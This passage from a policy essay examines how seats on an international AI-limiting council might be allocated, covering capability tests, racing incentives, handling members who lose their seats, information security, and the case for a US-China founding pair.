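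The test requires a 5 per cent share of the total, so no more than twenty states could qualify at once, even as chips got cheaper. But it would miss some important governments. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might have few large clusters of its own, and its disputed status complicates any seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules by declaration, as it does with nuclear inspections. The Netherlands, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, would also fail a test based on data centres. The Council could reserve a few elected places for suppliers, but that would reintroduce the discretion that the test was meant to remove.

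More members would also make consensus harder. If each member independently supports 90 per cent of sensible decisions, two members will agree on 81 per cent of them, five on 59 per cent and ten on 35 per cent. Each newcomer could also veto surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues similarly favour a small Council because it can respond faster when few parties have to agree to a change. If any four of five members could decide, they would adopt 92 per cent of the same decisions, compared with 81 per cent for the two founders by consensus. But the founders would have to give up their vetoes, which would probably be harder to negotiate than new seats.

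### Would states race to qualify?

Basing seats on capability may reward the behaviour an agreement aims to slow down. The incentive is clearest in SCSP's forum. In the example with thirteen companies, an eighth American company above the threshold would raise the American side's share of votes from 34 to 37 per cent. The US government could gain that share by subsidising a new laboratory, or perhaps by splitting a large company in two, without making any model safer.

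A government with 8 per cent of the world's computing power might well buy more chips if it needed 10 per cent for a seat, even if leading companies would race anyway. This incentive mainly affects states just below the threshold, so the damage depends on how many there are.

A better reply is to count capability only if the state acquired it within the rules. In the revised draft, only registered chips would count, and illegal training runs would disqualify a state. Governments that want a council seat would then have a reason to declare all their chips, which would make inspection easier. A seat would also cost money, because the existing draft requires council members to pay for the coalition's regular budget.

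States could still race to own legal chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with many chips could abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the seats encouraged more states to acquire that many chips, the agreement would become less stable. Limiting each country's total chips would reduce this danger, but it would also freeze the list of members.

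### What happens to a member that loses its seat?

A government that loses its vote may decide that it no longer owes the other members anything. The danger depends on why it lost its vote. A member removed because its computing power has declined can do less damage than before, but one removed for breaking the rules may be as powerful as ever, and the others would lose influence over it when they most need it.

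An AI body should therefore treat declining members differently from powerful members that break the rules. A declining member could lose its vote but keep attending debates as an observer. It could also remain a party to the agreement, with the same duties, inspections and access to chips as other states. It would be better to keep a powerful rule-breaker as a member, under tighter inspection and without a vote on its own case, because expulsion would release it from the duties the other members most want it to fulfil.

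Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a state that leaves voluntarily would have to give a year's notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. It would still face the risk of military action if it tried to build superintelligence. They note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, and enforcement against the United States or China would be much harder. The stronger options they mention include switches that would let each of the two countries permanently disable the other's clusters, though neither would accept that easily.

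Under the plans proposed by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield, a state that loses approval also loses trade. This gives states a strong incentive to comply as long as the approved group controls something valuable. Belfield argues that states cannot get around the rule by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left the stricter version of their plan, which makes trade restrictions a condition of certification, others could follow.

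Small states are easier to bring back into compliance. Trager and colleagues describe how the UN's civil aviation agency found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016. Agency staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country had resolved it. An AI organisation could help a state with weak regulators in the same way, but training would not help if a government understood the rules and had chosen to break them.

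### Would frequent changes weaken commitment?

Governments may be reluctant to accept expensive limits if they don't know who will be enforcing them next year. The revised draft partly addresses this by keeping the duties fixed while the voters change. The gap between 10 and 5 per cent also keeps a member from losing its seat because of a small change in one register.

Information is a harder problem. The Council would see reports on training runs, chip locations and intelligence from other members, and a member that left after a year would keep that knowledge. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. They would reduce this risk in AI by letting each government inspect its own companies, with the international body checking only the government's work.

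A rotating council could apply the same idea by separating votes from access. New members could vote on limits and budgets immediately but see sensitive files only when a decision required them. Adan and colleagues expect states with full access to the network's shared resources to have strong cybersecurity. That condition would be sensible for any AI body, but existing members could also use it to keep rivals out.

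### Would the founders accept the test, and who would run it?

Founders have an obvious reason to reject a rule that could remove them. But the United States and China would pass almost any capability test at first, so agreeing to one would put their membership at little risk in the near future. A government that expects to stay powerful may even prefer a rule that would remove a declining rival. These incentives may not be enough to persuade founders, since the founders of the Antarctic Treaty exempted themselves from the research test they set for others.

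They might also accept the rule and abolish it later. Under the existing draft, the Council can amend any article by consensus, and every member would have an interest in making its own seat permanent. The membership article would need stronger protection, such as requiring two-thirds of all parties to approve any amendment to it. The unanimity rule in *Article XIV* would protect it even better, but then a single party could stop the others from correcting a bad test.

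Who does the testing matters just as much. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council appoints the head of the technical body, can dismiss that person at any time, and can veto the body's decisions. If the technical body reported that China had fallen below 5 per cent, China could veto the report. An automatic rule would therefore work only if the Council could not dismiss the head on its own or veto findings about membership.

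Even then, governments would argue about which chips to count. The IAEA has its outgoing board judge which states qualify, which is openly political but avoids disputes over a formula. With a register of chips to check, AI negotiators could probably use a formula for most cases and leave the rest to a vote.

### Should capability count at all?

Many of these difficulties would go away if seats did not depend on capability. Trager and colleagues argue that AI governance affects everyone, but that not everyone now has meaningful representation. A compliance test would reward governments for regulating their companies, and any state could pass it by adopting and enforcing the right laws, without training a model or buying chips. The test would also remain useful as capability spread, because a state with a downloaded model needs good regulation as much as one that built its own.

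However, powerful states may not join a body that gives them no extra influence, as Trager and colleagues concede, and an agreement to limit training needs those states. A compliance test also depends on who writes the standards. Belfield expects his chips agreement to draw the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it creates two classes of state. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent losing access to them under rules written by American allies.

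A combination seems more workable, in which any state that met the standards could join and capability would decide only some of the seats on the board. The IAEA provides modest support for this, since it reserves seats for advanced nuclear states and Belfield still counts 178 of the UN's 193 members in it. However, governments also join for help with nuclear energy.

### The case for letting two powers decide

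The opposite view is that the United States and China should decide because nobody else can make an agreement work. In a shorter version of the MIRI paper, presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues attribute the two-member start to "underlying geopolitical realities". They believe that if both countries were worried enough about superintelligence, the two could persuade nearly all other states to join and suppress development in the rest. Two members could also change the rules quickly when the technology changed.

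This is a good argument for starting with two members. Neither government is likely to submit to a council that could outvote it on its most important technology, and waiting for a fair formula could mean no agreement at all. The two members could also create the registers and inspections that a later test would rely on.

But the argument depends on what the two countries can do now. If a third state acquired enough computing power to wreck the agreement, the same reasoning would justify giving it a seat, and if China or the United States lost that power, the reasoning would no longer justify its veto. Other states would also be subject to enforcement, which could include strikes on their data centres. They would have more reason to accept this if the two governments ordering it could lose their seats under the same test.
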